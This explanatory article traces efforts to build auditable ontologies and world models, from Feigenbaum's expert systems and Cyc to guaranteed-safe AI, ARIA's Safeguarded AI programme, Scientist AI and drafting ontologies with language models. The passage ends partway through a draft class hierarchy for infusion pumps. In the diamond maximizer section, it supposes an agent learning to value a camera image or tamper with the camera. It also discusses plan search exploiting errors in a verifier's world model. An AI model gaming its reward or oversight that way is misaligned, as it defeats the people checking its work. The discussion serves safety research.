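# Using language models to draft ontologies, knowledge graphs and world models that people can audit

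## What ontologies and knowledge graphs are, and why writing them by hand was slow

In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations that can hold between them, and the rules that apply to them. A knowledge graph is a large set of facts about particular things, such as cities or drugs. Both are explicit models, or written descriptions of a domain that a person can read and correct and a program can compute with. AI researchers have wanted large explicit models for about fifty years but have rarely been able to build them, because writing them by hand took too much work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a first draft quickly. It is much less clear whether people can audit such a draft, meaning check it well enough to rely on it, though several AI safety proposals assume they can.

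### A small example: infusion pumps

An infusion pump is the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A very small ontology of these pumps could have four classes (the usual word for kinds of things), two relations and one rule:

- Classes: infusion pump; syringe pump, which is a kind of infusion pump; drug; patient.
- Relations: *delivers*, from an infusion pump to a drug; *serves*, from an infusion pump to a patient.
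- Rule: an infusion pump serves at most one patient.

Facts about particular pumps go into the knowledge graph rather than this list. Each is stored as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Pump 12, delivers, morphine" or "Pump 12, serves, Patient A". Färber (2017), in *Linked Data Quality of DBpedia, Freebase, OpenCyc, Wikidata, and YAGO*, traces the current use of "knowledge graph" to Google in 2012 and formally defines the graph as a finite set of triples (s, p, o), with s ∈ U ∪ B, p ∈ U and o ∈ U ∪ B ∪ L. U is the set of web identifiers, B the set of placeholders for things without an identifier, and L the set of plain values such as numbers and text. The relation must therefore have an identifier, even when the object is just a number.

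A reasoner is a program that derives the consequences of an ontology's rules and reports contradictions. Suppose the graph also contains "Pump 12, is a, syringe pump" and "Pump 12, serves, Patient B". The reasoner derives that Pump 12 is an infusion pump, so the rule covers it, and it finds two patients where the rule allows one. In OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, two names may refer to the same thing unless someone states otherwise, so the reasoner concludes that Patient A and Patient B are the same person. It reports a contradiction only if the model also declares them different. An auditor could easily fail to notice that this declaration is missing.

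A world model is a description that predicts what will happen in an environment after a given action, which neither the ontology nor the graph does. If the syringe holds 50 millilitres and a nurse raises the rate from 5 to 10 millilitres an hour, the world model should predict that the syringe will be empty in five hours instead of ten.

Working ontologies are far larger. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 9,000 concepts, each with 16 properties on average. Much of its usefulness comes from inheritance. Anything placed under "device" acquires the properties of devices, such as typically being made of metal and being able to contain physical objects. Inheritance also makes some checks automatic. If someone proposes circuit breakers as parts of an electrical panel, a program can confirm that a circuit breaker is a physical object,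 as the inherited constraint requires. The ontology took three decades to build, or roughly 300 concepts a year.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Researchers first treated this slowness as a problem in its own right when they built expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reproduced a specialist's judgement as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built several, including PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist and extracted 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. As they ran further cases, the physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and inconsistencies in his own rules. On 150 new cases, the finished program agreed with his diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the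 time.

PUFF covered a field small enough to fit into 55 rules. Building it took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers', or as much as 15 hours of work per rule. Feigenbaum presents this as quick, and by the standards of the day it was.

Feigenbaum explained that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Asking experts for their rules directly therefore doesn't work, and someone has to draw the rules out case by case. He called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful intelligent programs, and researchers still call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

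Feigenbaum's group accepted the expense partly because explicit rules let users question the program. A doctor using MYCIN, the group's system for diagnosing blood infections, could ask why it needed certain information or how it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN would show the rules involved. Feigenbaum thought doctors would never have accepted MYCIN otherwise. He wrote that an agent that cannot explain itself raises the question of "who is in control of the agent's activity". People now make a very similar argument for auditing.

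The group also tried to automate knowledge acquisition. Its program META-DENDRAL used measurements of known molecules to infer rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify compounds. Some of its rule sets rivalled those of the collaborating chemists, and one batch was new enough to appear in a major chemistry journal. But META-DENDRAL searched among rules in a notation that people had already designed for this kind of chemistry, and nobody had such a notation for everyday life.

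### Cyc

Doug Lenat, whose doctoral work Feigenbaum's paper describes, set out to supply one with Cyc, a project he began in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compares it to an expert system whose domain is all everyday objects and actions. It was meant to contain facts that nobody writes down because every reader already knows them, for example that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

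Lenat argued that people had to enter common-sense knowledge by hand because a machine would already need it to learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases. He planned for people to write a million axioms (formal statements that a reasoner takes as given), and for the system to acquire the rest from the mid-1990s, largely by reading and machine learning.

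The first part of the plan for Cyc went roughly as expected, and by 1995 a person-century of work had produced about a million axioms over about 100,000 concepts. The planned handover to machine learning did not follow. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the effort at 2,000 person-years and the knowledge base at tens of millions of hand-authored assertions. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024) give an original estimate of 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, and a total of about 1,000 person-years, $120 million and 21 million axioms by 2017. The two effort figures differ, but by either one Cyc took several times the work originally estimated.

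Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc's staff wrote axioms. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist wrote that down, generalised it as far as possible ("animals have heads"), and added related facts: a horse has one head, keeps it for life and shares it with no other horse. Software suggested generalisations and pointed out conflicts with existing axioms. One general rule, that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other, replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements about pairs of species. Larger teams generally got less done in total, so hiring more people did not help much.

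Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, each Cyc axiom took about 12 minutes on the 1995 figures and about 6 on the 2017 figures. Both are averages over the whole project, so later axioms may have come faster, but two decades of better tools seem to have only roughly halved the time per axiom. Even 12 minutes is far less than the 15 hours PUFF took per rule. Cyc's staff didn't have to interview anyone to learn common-sense facts such as that horses have heads, but there was no obvious limit to how many such facts they would have to write down.

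Cyc did produce reasoning that people could read. Lenat and Marcus give the example of asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the answer is no and combines that assumption with six everyday axioms, including that people love their children and that a first step is a significant accomplishment. After several inferences it reaches a contradiction, so the answer is yes, and the chain of inferences is the explanation. Because the axioms hold only by default, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. A prototype from the 1990s applied the same kind of knowledge to company records and could flag an employee whose hiring date came before their birth.

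Making Cyc reason quickly was harder. Cyc started with a format much like today's knowledge graphs, but triples are awkward for a statement as simple as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", let alone for what one government believes another wants. Its staff moved to a much richer logic, which had no fast general method of reasoning. They ended up with more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, many with their own redundant copies of the knowledge. They switched off the general theorem prover after it timed out on over a million queries in a row. Anyone can read a single Cyc axiom, but an auditor would also need to understand the 1,100 reasoners to predict what the whole system will conclude.

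The value of all this common sense is hard to judge because few outsiders could try Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its makers declared it ready for practical use after 31 years. Liu, in the obituary-style essay *Cyc*, judges that it never reached intellectual maturity and that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. According to Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, the field still has not settled how far an application can get without hand-written common sense. They also note that many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as machine translation and speech understanding, have advanced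 a great deal anyway, with much of the progress coming from neural networks.

### What a statement costs

The usual price comparison comes from *How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018). *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) reports its figures as about 2 dollars per statement curated by hand and about 1 cent per statement extracted automatically. Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, held about 1.2 billion statements when that paper was written. At those prices, a graph of that size would cost 2.4 billion dollars to curate by hand and 12 million dollars to extract automatically.

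The 2-dollar figure treats all statements as equal, but some cover far more than others. Lenat had already called the number of assertions a red herring in 1995, because one axiom saying that occupations rarely overlap spared Cyc a million lines such as "surgeons are rarely masons". An ontologist who generalises well writes fewer statements, so each one looks more expensive. Cyc cost 120 million dollars for 21 million axioms, or nearly 6 dollars each. The price of writing a statement also leaves out the cost of keeping it true. For example, a hospital that buys new pumps has to pay someone to update the graph.

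The 1-cent figure leaves out more. Veseli and colleagues describe this end of the range as highly automated scraping of infoboxes, the fact panels on Wikipedia pages, which volunteers had already filled in. Scraping also can't collect anything that no one put in a panel, which includes nearly everything Cyc was meant to contain. Automated methods also make errors. Veseli and colleagues recount that Google did not put its automatically built Knowledge Vault into production, partly because it fell short of 99 percent accuracy.

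### Why language models reopened the question

Lenat was wrong about word statistics. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, without hand-written axioms. Much of the knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote down must therefore be present, in some form, in the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People can't read those numbers as they would read axioms, but they can ask a model to write the knowledge down.

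Veseli and colleagues estimated the cost of filling gaps in Wikidata with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It was about 0.7 cents for each statement they would keep, or 168,000 dollars for 27 million new statements. Human raters checked a sample of 800, and the estimated accuracy was 90 percent, so about 2.7 million of the new statements would be false, with nothing to mark them. Checking all 27 million for one minute each would take one person about 225 working years. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to look for them, and the price per statement doesn't include that labor.

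Nirenburg and colleagues want to use language models to fill an ontology rather than replace it. They point out that when a language model asserts something false, there is no entry to inspect and correct. Chaudhri and colleagues want something similar on a larger scale. Their paper, which came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, calls for a public successor to Cyc, a body of curated knowledge "that can be examined and verified by humans". Each piece would include its source and the context in which it holds, written in a language richer than triples. Engineers could install modules of it as easily as a software library. They expect it to be useful where rules exist and mistakes are expensive, such as calculating income tax, and in fields like biomedicine, where the same drug can raise or lower a gene's activity depending on circumstances.

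The case for such a resource is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much the resource would add to a system that already has a strong language model. The paper does propose testing this on whole suites of tasks. It also describes using language models to write the most basic layer of knowledge, about time, space and causes, as under-explored.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

When a language model drafts an explicit model, the draft can be judged on accuracy, which is how closely it agrees with the world, and on faithfulness, which is how closely it agrees with what the learner knows or believes, true or false. The learner is the trained system whose knowledge is being written out. Saying that it believes something is shorthand here for a pattern in its answers, predictions and actions.

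Suppose a language model drafts the pump ontology and includes a line allowing one pump to serve two patients. A nurse reviewing the draft replaces that line with the correct rule. The ontology now describes pumps more accurately, but if the language model still plans as though patients can share a pump, the ontology is less faithful to the model than before. The correction would then mislead anyone reading the ontology to find out what the model will do, because it removes the line that showed the model's mistaken assumption.

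Checking the draft against pump manuals and hospital records tests only its accuracy. Testing its faithfulness also requires examining the learner. The draft may have been unfaithful before the nurse saw it, because the ontology a language model writes on request may not match what the model relies on for other tasks.

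## Deciding what the explicit model is for

The nurse's correction to the pump ontology helps a hospital that wants to check an automatic pump controller before switching it on, but it hinders a researcher who wants to predict the language model's mistakes. Other people want to query the explicit model directly instead of using an autonomous agent. AI safety researchers have proposed explicit models for all three purposes, and an audit has to meet quite different requirements for each.

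### A model to verify an agent against

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple proposed dividing an advanced AI system into parts that learn a model of the world, plan against that model, and act. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, already has a similar division, but its designers did not train its model to be readable. Dalrymple wanted a model that people could read, so that they could state their requirements in its terms. Before the system acted, a program would prove that the plan met those requirements.

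AI services that he called modellers would do most of the writing. They would propose formal descriptions of real-world data and gradually extend an ontology that both people and machines could use. People would do "something more like code review and natural-language feedback". For the pumps, a modeller might propose an equation for how fast a syringe empties, and a pharmacist would approve it or send it back. Software would record who had approved each piece, where one reviewer deferred to another, and where reviewers had agreed to disagree. Some modellers would search for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. If the model allowed a syringe to refill itself overnight, for example, it would be missing a rule.

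The plan depends on what Dalrymple called the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that developers can train a purely predictive world model that is broad and accurate enough to end the period of acute danger from AI, and that a group of people can fully understand this model collectively, the way people understand existing science, even if no one person understands all of it. Dalrymple admitted that this was speculative, but he thought building such a model was much more plausible than extracting the same knowledge from a system trained as one opaque whole.

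He also argued that if the hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This argument is convincing for the proofs, which a simple program can check, but less so for the model. A group of experts can believe they understand a model that leaves out something important, and a proof carried out inside that model will not reveal the omission.

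Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals, which they call guaranteed-safe AI. Each combines a world model, a safety specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI system meets the specification within the world model. The specification for a pump controller might be that no patient ever receives more than the prescribed dose. The verifier needs the world model because this specification is about patients, and without a model it could only prove things about the controller's inputs and outputs.

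The controller itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. If the verifier shows that its behaviour is acceptable within the world model, the guarantee stands, however the network represents pumps internally. For this use, the world model's accuracy therefore matters, but its faithfulness hardly does. The exception is a rule that Dalrymple and colleagues consider, under which a chatbot must never give advice that it believes to be harmful. The rule would avoid having to model every consequence of the advice, but a verifier could check it only if someone had a reliable way of extracting the chatbot's beliefs, so faithfulness would matter again.

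The same paper ranks world models on six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What supports trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people made |
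| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-written | A full audit by human experts in the domain |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No world model to trust |

A probabilistic causal model specifies the relevant quantities, which ones influence which, and the probabilities of the effects. At level 2, a trained system produces many such models and weights them by plausibility. Experts take a model they already trust, such as the published account of how the body clears morphine, and check that the system gives it a reasonably high weight. This takes much less work than reading every model, but it tests the system only where people already have a good model. The system could give the textbook account of morphine a high weight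 and still be badly wrong about how a pump behaves when two alarms sound together, which no textbook covers.

At level 3, the experts read the whole model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using language models to write world models as probabilistic programs, which they place at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit them. A program can therefore move from level 2 to level 3 unchanged if experts read all of it and find nothing wrong. Whether people can review formal models of any size well enough to justify that move is a separate question. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main difficulty is making the programs predict accurately, rather than reviewing them.

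### How quickly model error weakens a proof

Even a fully audited model will sometimes be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simple formula for what this does to a proof. Suppose that a verifier has proved a controller safe for n steps within the model, and that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The controller is then safe in the real world with probability at least

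(1 − ε)^n.

The proof applies for as long as the model is right. The model is right at one step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at n steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a pump controller acts once a minute and its model has ε = 0.001, the model is right on at least 99.9 percent of steps. Over 1,000 steps, or a little under 17 hours, the bound is 0.999^1000, which is about 0.37. Even a flawless proof about this model therefore guarantees only a 37 percent probability of safe operation over that period. Raising the probability to 99 percent would require an ε of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

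The 37 percent is a lower bound, and the real probability could be much higher, because many errors are harmless, such as being off by a second about when a syringe will empty. The formula also treats errors at each step as independent, but mistakes in a written model often come from a single bad rule. If the only doubt about the model is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one rule is false, the model has a 99.9 percent chance of being right for all 1,000 steps.

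A commenter who restated Dalrymple's 2022 plan objected, however, that anything capable of finding a plan that passes the proof also puts adversarial pressure on the proof. A search through millions of plans will favour those that look good within the model, including some that look good only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary hospital records could then be far too low for the situations the chosen plan leads to. To guard against this, the 2022 plan uses ranges of probabilities instead of single figures. For example, the model might use a range of 1 to 5 percent for the share of syringes that jam, and a plan would have to be acceptable at every value in that range.

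Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both readably and accurately. The model would list the actions a nurse might take, without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof would have to cover every case. A model in which the nurse may change the rate at any moment will seldom be wrong about the nurse. But the proof will succeed for fewer controllers, and those may be too cautious to be useful.

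Critics could object that the world is too complex for an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. But auditing needs a model that people can read, and the second reply doesn't show that anyone can write one that is equally accurate, since the accurate model might exist only as billions of numbers inside the dangerous system.

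### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to an attempt to build such a system, led by Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI agent to operate only within agreed limits. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would help experts write the world model and the specification. They would also search for proofs and help produce a controller that was easy to verify. The proofs would assume that the world models were right about what could happen, so the world models "must be audited by teams of humans".

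Dalrymple did not want to repeat Cyc. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the world is endlessly complex and that people should not try to build that complexity into AI systems by hand. The programme would therefore develop a "meta-ontology", a framework for writing ontologies and other models. Triples and differential equations are two such frameworks. In the pump example, ARIA would supply the notation for stating that an infusion pump serves at most one patient. AI systems would help write that rule and thousands of others, supervised by people who know about pumps.

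The thesis aimed for levels 2 to 4 and limited its test problems to fields in which scientists already agree on the basics, good measurements exist, and small disturbances do not swamp the predictions. Candidates included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, which are difficult mostly because they have so many parts. Even in these fields, someone had to collect the knowledge. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals while building its library of models, much as Feigenbaum's engineers had sat down with their lung physiologist.

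A separate machine-learning area was to fine-tune frontier models for tasks such as extracting mathematical models from scientific papers and discussing parts of a model with experts, much as in a code review. ARIA cancelled this area in late 2025, before choosing a team for the main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have selected none of the applicants. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway.

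ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, became its director in spring 2026. Her May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change of course. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing, storing, checking and auditing formal models and proofs. The second is that countries have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

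This was a reasonable response to events, but it postpones the hardest test of the original idea. Proving things about software requires a much smaller world model than running a hospital or a power grid. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, the world model for translating code between programming languages consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. All eight projects could succeed without providing much evidence about whether the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is true.

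Auditing remains central to the new plan. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Her thesis keeps climate, epidemics and the economy as later targets, and suggests that in such fields the programme may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a large concession, because an ontology can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it has every pump serving two patients. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

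Dalrymple, now an adviser, described the current approach in a July 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. People would treat the AI "kind of like uranium", keep it in a container, and take out only software that it has proved to meet their criteria. The approach no longer aims to prove that the AI itself is safe. Dalrymple has also become less worried. In a January 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he says that AI development is probably heading towards systems with broadly good values, although he still considers a 5 to 8 percent risk unacceptable.

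### The diamond maximizer

Verifying an agent against a separate model largely avoids the older problem of giving an agent a goal that refers to something in its own model of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, illustrated the problem by asking how you would program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because, unlike human welfare, people can define it exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Any remaining difficulty therefore can't come from vagueness in the goal.

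The puzzle is fairly easy with a hand-written ontology. The ontology has a class called "carbon atom" and a relation called "bonded to", so the programmer can tell the agent to count the carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours and to prefer futures with a higher count. A learned world model has no such labels. It may well represent carbon, because doing so helps it predict, but the programmer doesn't know where in the model to look. Rewarding the agent whenever a camera shows diamonds is not a safe substitute, because the agent might learn to value the camera image, which it could produce with glass or by tampering with the camera. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part of a learned model that corresponds to a human concept.

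A successful match between an agent's goal and its model can also stop holding when the agent learns more. Suppose the goal refers to carbon atoms, and the agent's first model treats atoms as indivisible. Its second model describes protons, neutrons and electrons, and has no basic entry for carbon atoms. Someone has to decide which arrangements of particles count as carbon, and whether to include rare forms with extra neutrons. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases like this, where an agent replaces its model and its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

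De Blanc's approach was to look for a translation between the states of the two models under which they behave as similarly as possible, and to use it to carry the goal across. If U₀(s) is the value of state s in the old model, and P(s | s′) is the probability that the translation assigns to s when the agent is in state s′ of the new model, then the new value can be written as

U₁(s′) = Σ P(s | s′) U₀(s),

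with the sum running over all the old states. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.8 to an old state containing ten diamonds, and with probability 0.2 to one containing none, its value is 8.

The method gives the agent a definite goal again, but not necessarily the one its designers intended, because it relies only on how the models behave. If the old model predicted exactly the same events for diamond and for some other crystal, a translation that swapped the two would fit as well as the correct one, and the agent might make the wrong crystal.

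In the guaranteed-safe proposals, the specification refers to entries in a model that people have written or read, so it doesn't matter how the agent itself represents carbon or patients. Someone still has to connect those entries to the physical world, so that the system can tell from sensor readings, for instance, whether a pump is attached to a patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows neural networks to make this connection in some specifications. The remaining problem is smaller, because people can test such a network on examples, but an error in the network would undermine the proof even if they had audited the ontology carefully.

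### A labelled map of a black box

Some researchers would prefer to read the agent's own model, using the explicit model as a set of labels. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes one version of this in *A better open-source human-legible world-model*. He expects future general AI to learn its common sense as a giant unlabelled data structure, as he believes both current machine learning and human brains do. A tool for looking inside would match things people understand to the contents of the black box. Most interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained systems, works on the black box, and Byrnes wants someone to prepare the human-legible model to match it to as well.

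Byrnes's first candidate was Cyc. In an earlier post, he had suggested buying out the company behind it and making its knowledge base public for use in interpretability. He is open to alternatives, and asks for the most comprehensive open-source model possible, with few errors and clear, unambiguous labels. He also describes a companion project, a program that would match entries in such a model with internal variables of a language model such as GPT-3. The matches could be fuzzy, so the entry "patient" might correspond to several internal variables that are each also involved in other concepts. Byrnes says he is not an interpretability expert and does not know whether the matching would work.

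Byrnes wants to buy Cyc and use it for labelling, which is not the job Lenat built it for. Lenat's axioms had to be true because a reasoner drew conclusions from them. For labelling, a false or outdated idea, such as the shared pump, is worth including if the learner might have learned it, because otherwise the tool would have no label for that mistake. Accuracy still helps, because true facts about a concept make it easier to recognise inside the network, but people would be relying on the match between the map and the learner.

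A prepared map can only contain concepts that its makers thought of, so it will lack any that a future system develops and no person has. Such concepts are quite likely in a system much better at science than people are, and they are the ones people would most want to understand. A partial map would still be useful for more ordinary questions, such as whether the system is representing a lie or a weapon, if someone can show that the map's concepts really match the system's.

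### A source of knowledge used in place of an agent

A world model can be part of a system that neither acts nor monitors an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the greatest dangers come from systems that combine intelligence with goals and the ability to act, and that people could get much of the benefit of AI from a system that only explains and predicts. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories about the causes of its observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

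The system keeps many theories in play and weights each by its probability given the data. In the usual notation, with T for a theory, D for the data, X for a question and Y for a possible answer,

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose that a hospital asks whether a certain alarm means a blocked line. One theory has a weight of 0.7 and gives a 10 percent chance of a blockage, and a rival with a weight of 0.3 gives 60 percent. The answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 percent. A system that had settled on the likelier theory would have answered 10 percent, and a nurse might have ignored the alarm.

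Bengio and colleagues want this system to be accurate about the world rather than about what people write. It would observe that a manual contains the sentence "this pump serves one patient" and treat the sentence's truth as a hidden cause to be inferred, since the manual's author might be mistaken or lying. The best solution to the training objective is a single correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The real system would only approximate that solution. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

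The theories would be written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language, so people could audit them. But the answers would come from a neural network trained to approximate what follows from the theories, because calculating the sum exactly would take far too long. A person who had read and approved every theory would still need evidence that the network's answers followed from them, so faithfulness matters even though the system's purpose is accuracy.

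Bengio and colleagues also intend Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. In that role, the model would serve the same purpose as the world models in guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places a closely related approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks, so people could use such a guardrail without auditing all of its theories. As a first step, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanations, which would offer weaker assurances but could be ready much sooner.

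Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes in *Large Knowledge Models* (updated in 2025) that AI systems compile all public information into a shared store that people and language models can consult. He too describes a tool rather than an autonomous entity. The store would record what people claim to know, along with the evidence and disagreements, and would add conclusions that readers could trace to their sources. Drexler would keep the knowledge as vectors, long lists of numbers that encode meaning, because he thinks they can express more than text, so people could not read the store as they would a written ontology. Each item would carry notes on its sources, and operators could add or remove items without retraining anything.

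Drexler's design would make it easier to trace a claim to its source than it is with a language model, whose weights contain no citations. An auditor could find the original document and read it. But the claim itself would be stored as a vector, so the auditor would need a model to translate it into words and would have to trust the translation. An auditor can read and check a triple such as "Pump 12, delivers, morphine" directly.

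Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, set out a more ambitious plan in 2025. He wants to produce a powerful world model, with no agent attached, that people can understand and use to work out how to escape the dangers of AI. He proposes searching for the shortest program that reproduces a very large and varied dataset, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. To be short, the program would have to define each regularity once and reuse it, as scientists do when they explain tissues in terms of cells. If it needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest way to introduce them would be a chain of simple definitions starting from familiar ones. People could then follow the chain, much as they learn new physics from a textbook.

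If this worked, it would also solve much of the diamond maximizer problem, because the learned ontology would include a way to translate it back into human concepts. But a readable language does not make every program in it readable. Some short Python programs are very hard to understand, sometimes harder than long ones. Ruthenis accepts that he is relying partly on the universe being understandable in simple steps. The plan is also at an early stage. He considered the theory of how to learn a single abstraction well developed, but had barely begun to work on how to divide raw data into pieces from which abstractions can be learned.

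The main attraction of all three proposals is knowledge that people do not already have, which also makes their output hard to audit. A nurse who knows pumps can correct a false rule about them, but nobody can correct a new theory of disease that way. Its auditors would have to derive predictions from it and compare them with fresh observations. If a language model wrote the theory down, the language model's own good predictions would support the theory only if the written version faithfully described what the language model had used to make them.

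## Drafting an ontology with a language model

Ontology engineers had a procedure for writing ontologies long before language models existed. They set the scope, write the questions the ontology must answer, collect terms, arrange them into classes, define relations, write rules, and reuse what they can from existing ontologies. A language model can now attempt each of these steps.

NeOn-GPT, a program that takes a language model through the established NeOn method one prompt at a time, covers all of them. In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues used it to draft 16 ontologies, one for each combination of four models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2) and four subjects (wine, chemical information, environmental microbiology and sewer networks). They compared each draft with an ontology that experts had written.

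*Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering* (Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón, 2025), a systematic review from the Ontology Engineering Group in Madrid, is the best guide to the field as a whole. It found 36 relevant papers from 2018 to May 2025 and divided them into 49 studies of single tasks. Of these studies, 31 concern building the ontology itself and only one concerns maintaining it. Fourteen report no experiment, and only five involved people in the drafting. Most used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or open models of the same period. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, so current scores would probably be higher than the figures below.

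### Scope and competency questions

The scope states what the ontology is for, who will use it and what it leaves out. In NeOn-GPT, people describe the subject in 120 to 150 words and choose 10 to 15 key terms. The language model, prompted to act as an expert in the field, expands these into a list of requirements. For the infusion pumps, a hospital might write that the ontology should support checks on an automatic pump controller and cover pumps, drugs, patients and infusion rates, but not purchasing or repairs.

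The next step is to write competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. Examples are "Which drug is this pump delivering?" and "Can a syringe pump serve two patients at once?" Whoever drafts the ontology uses these questions to decide what to include, and engineers can later turn them into queries and run them as tests. NeOn-GPT gives the model six sample questions and prompts it to write more like them.

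Language models produce many plausible questions, but more questions don't settle the scope. Zhao, Hu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Interaction Design with Large Language Models* that the right scope is often ill-defined and that nobody can fully anticipate it. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) compares open and closed models and finds that no single model covers all the requirements. It recommends combining several models and having people refine the result.

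The expert may help most at this step by adding a question that the model left out. If nobody asks what happens when a nurse changes the syringe during an infusion, the draft may well have no class for that event. Running the competency questions as tests will not reveal the gap, because that question is not among them.

### From a question to a class hierarchy

Given the question "Can a syringe pump serve two patients at once?", the language model first picks out the terms "syringe pump" and "patient". It then writes candidate triples, such as "syringe pump, serves, patient". Other questions supply "drug" and *delivers*. Next it sorts the terms into classes and adds more general classes above them. A draft for the pumps might look like this:

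- Medical device
  - Infusion pump
    - Syringe pump
    - Volumetric pump
- Drug
  - Opioid
- Patient

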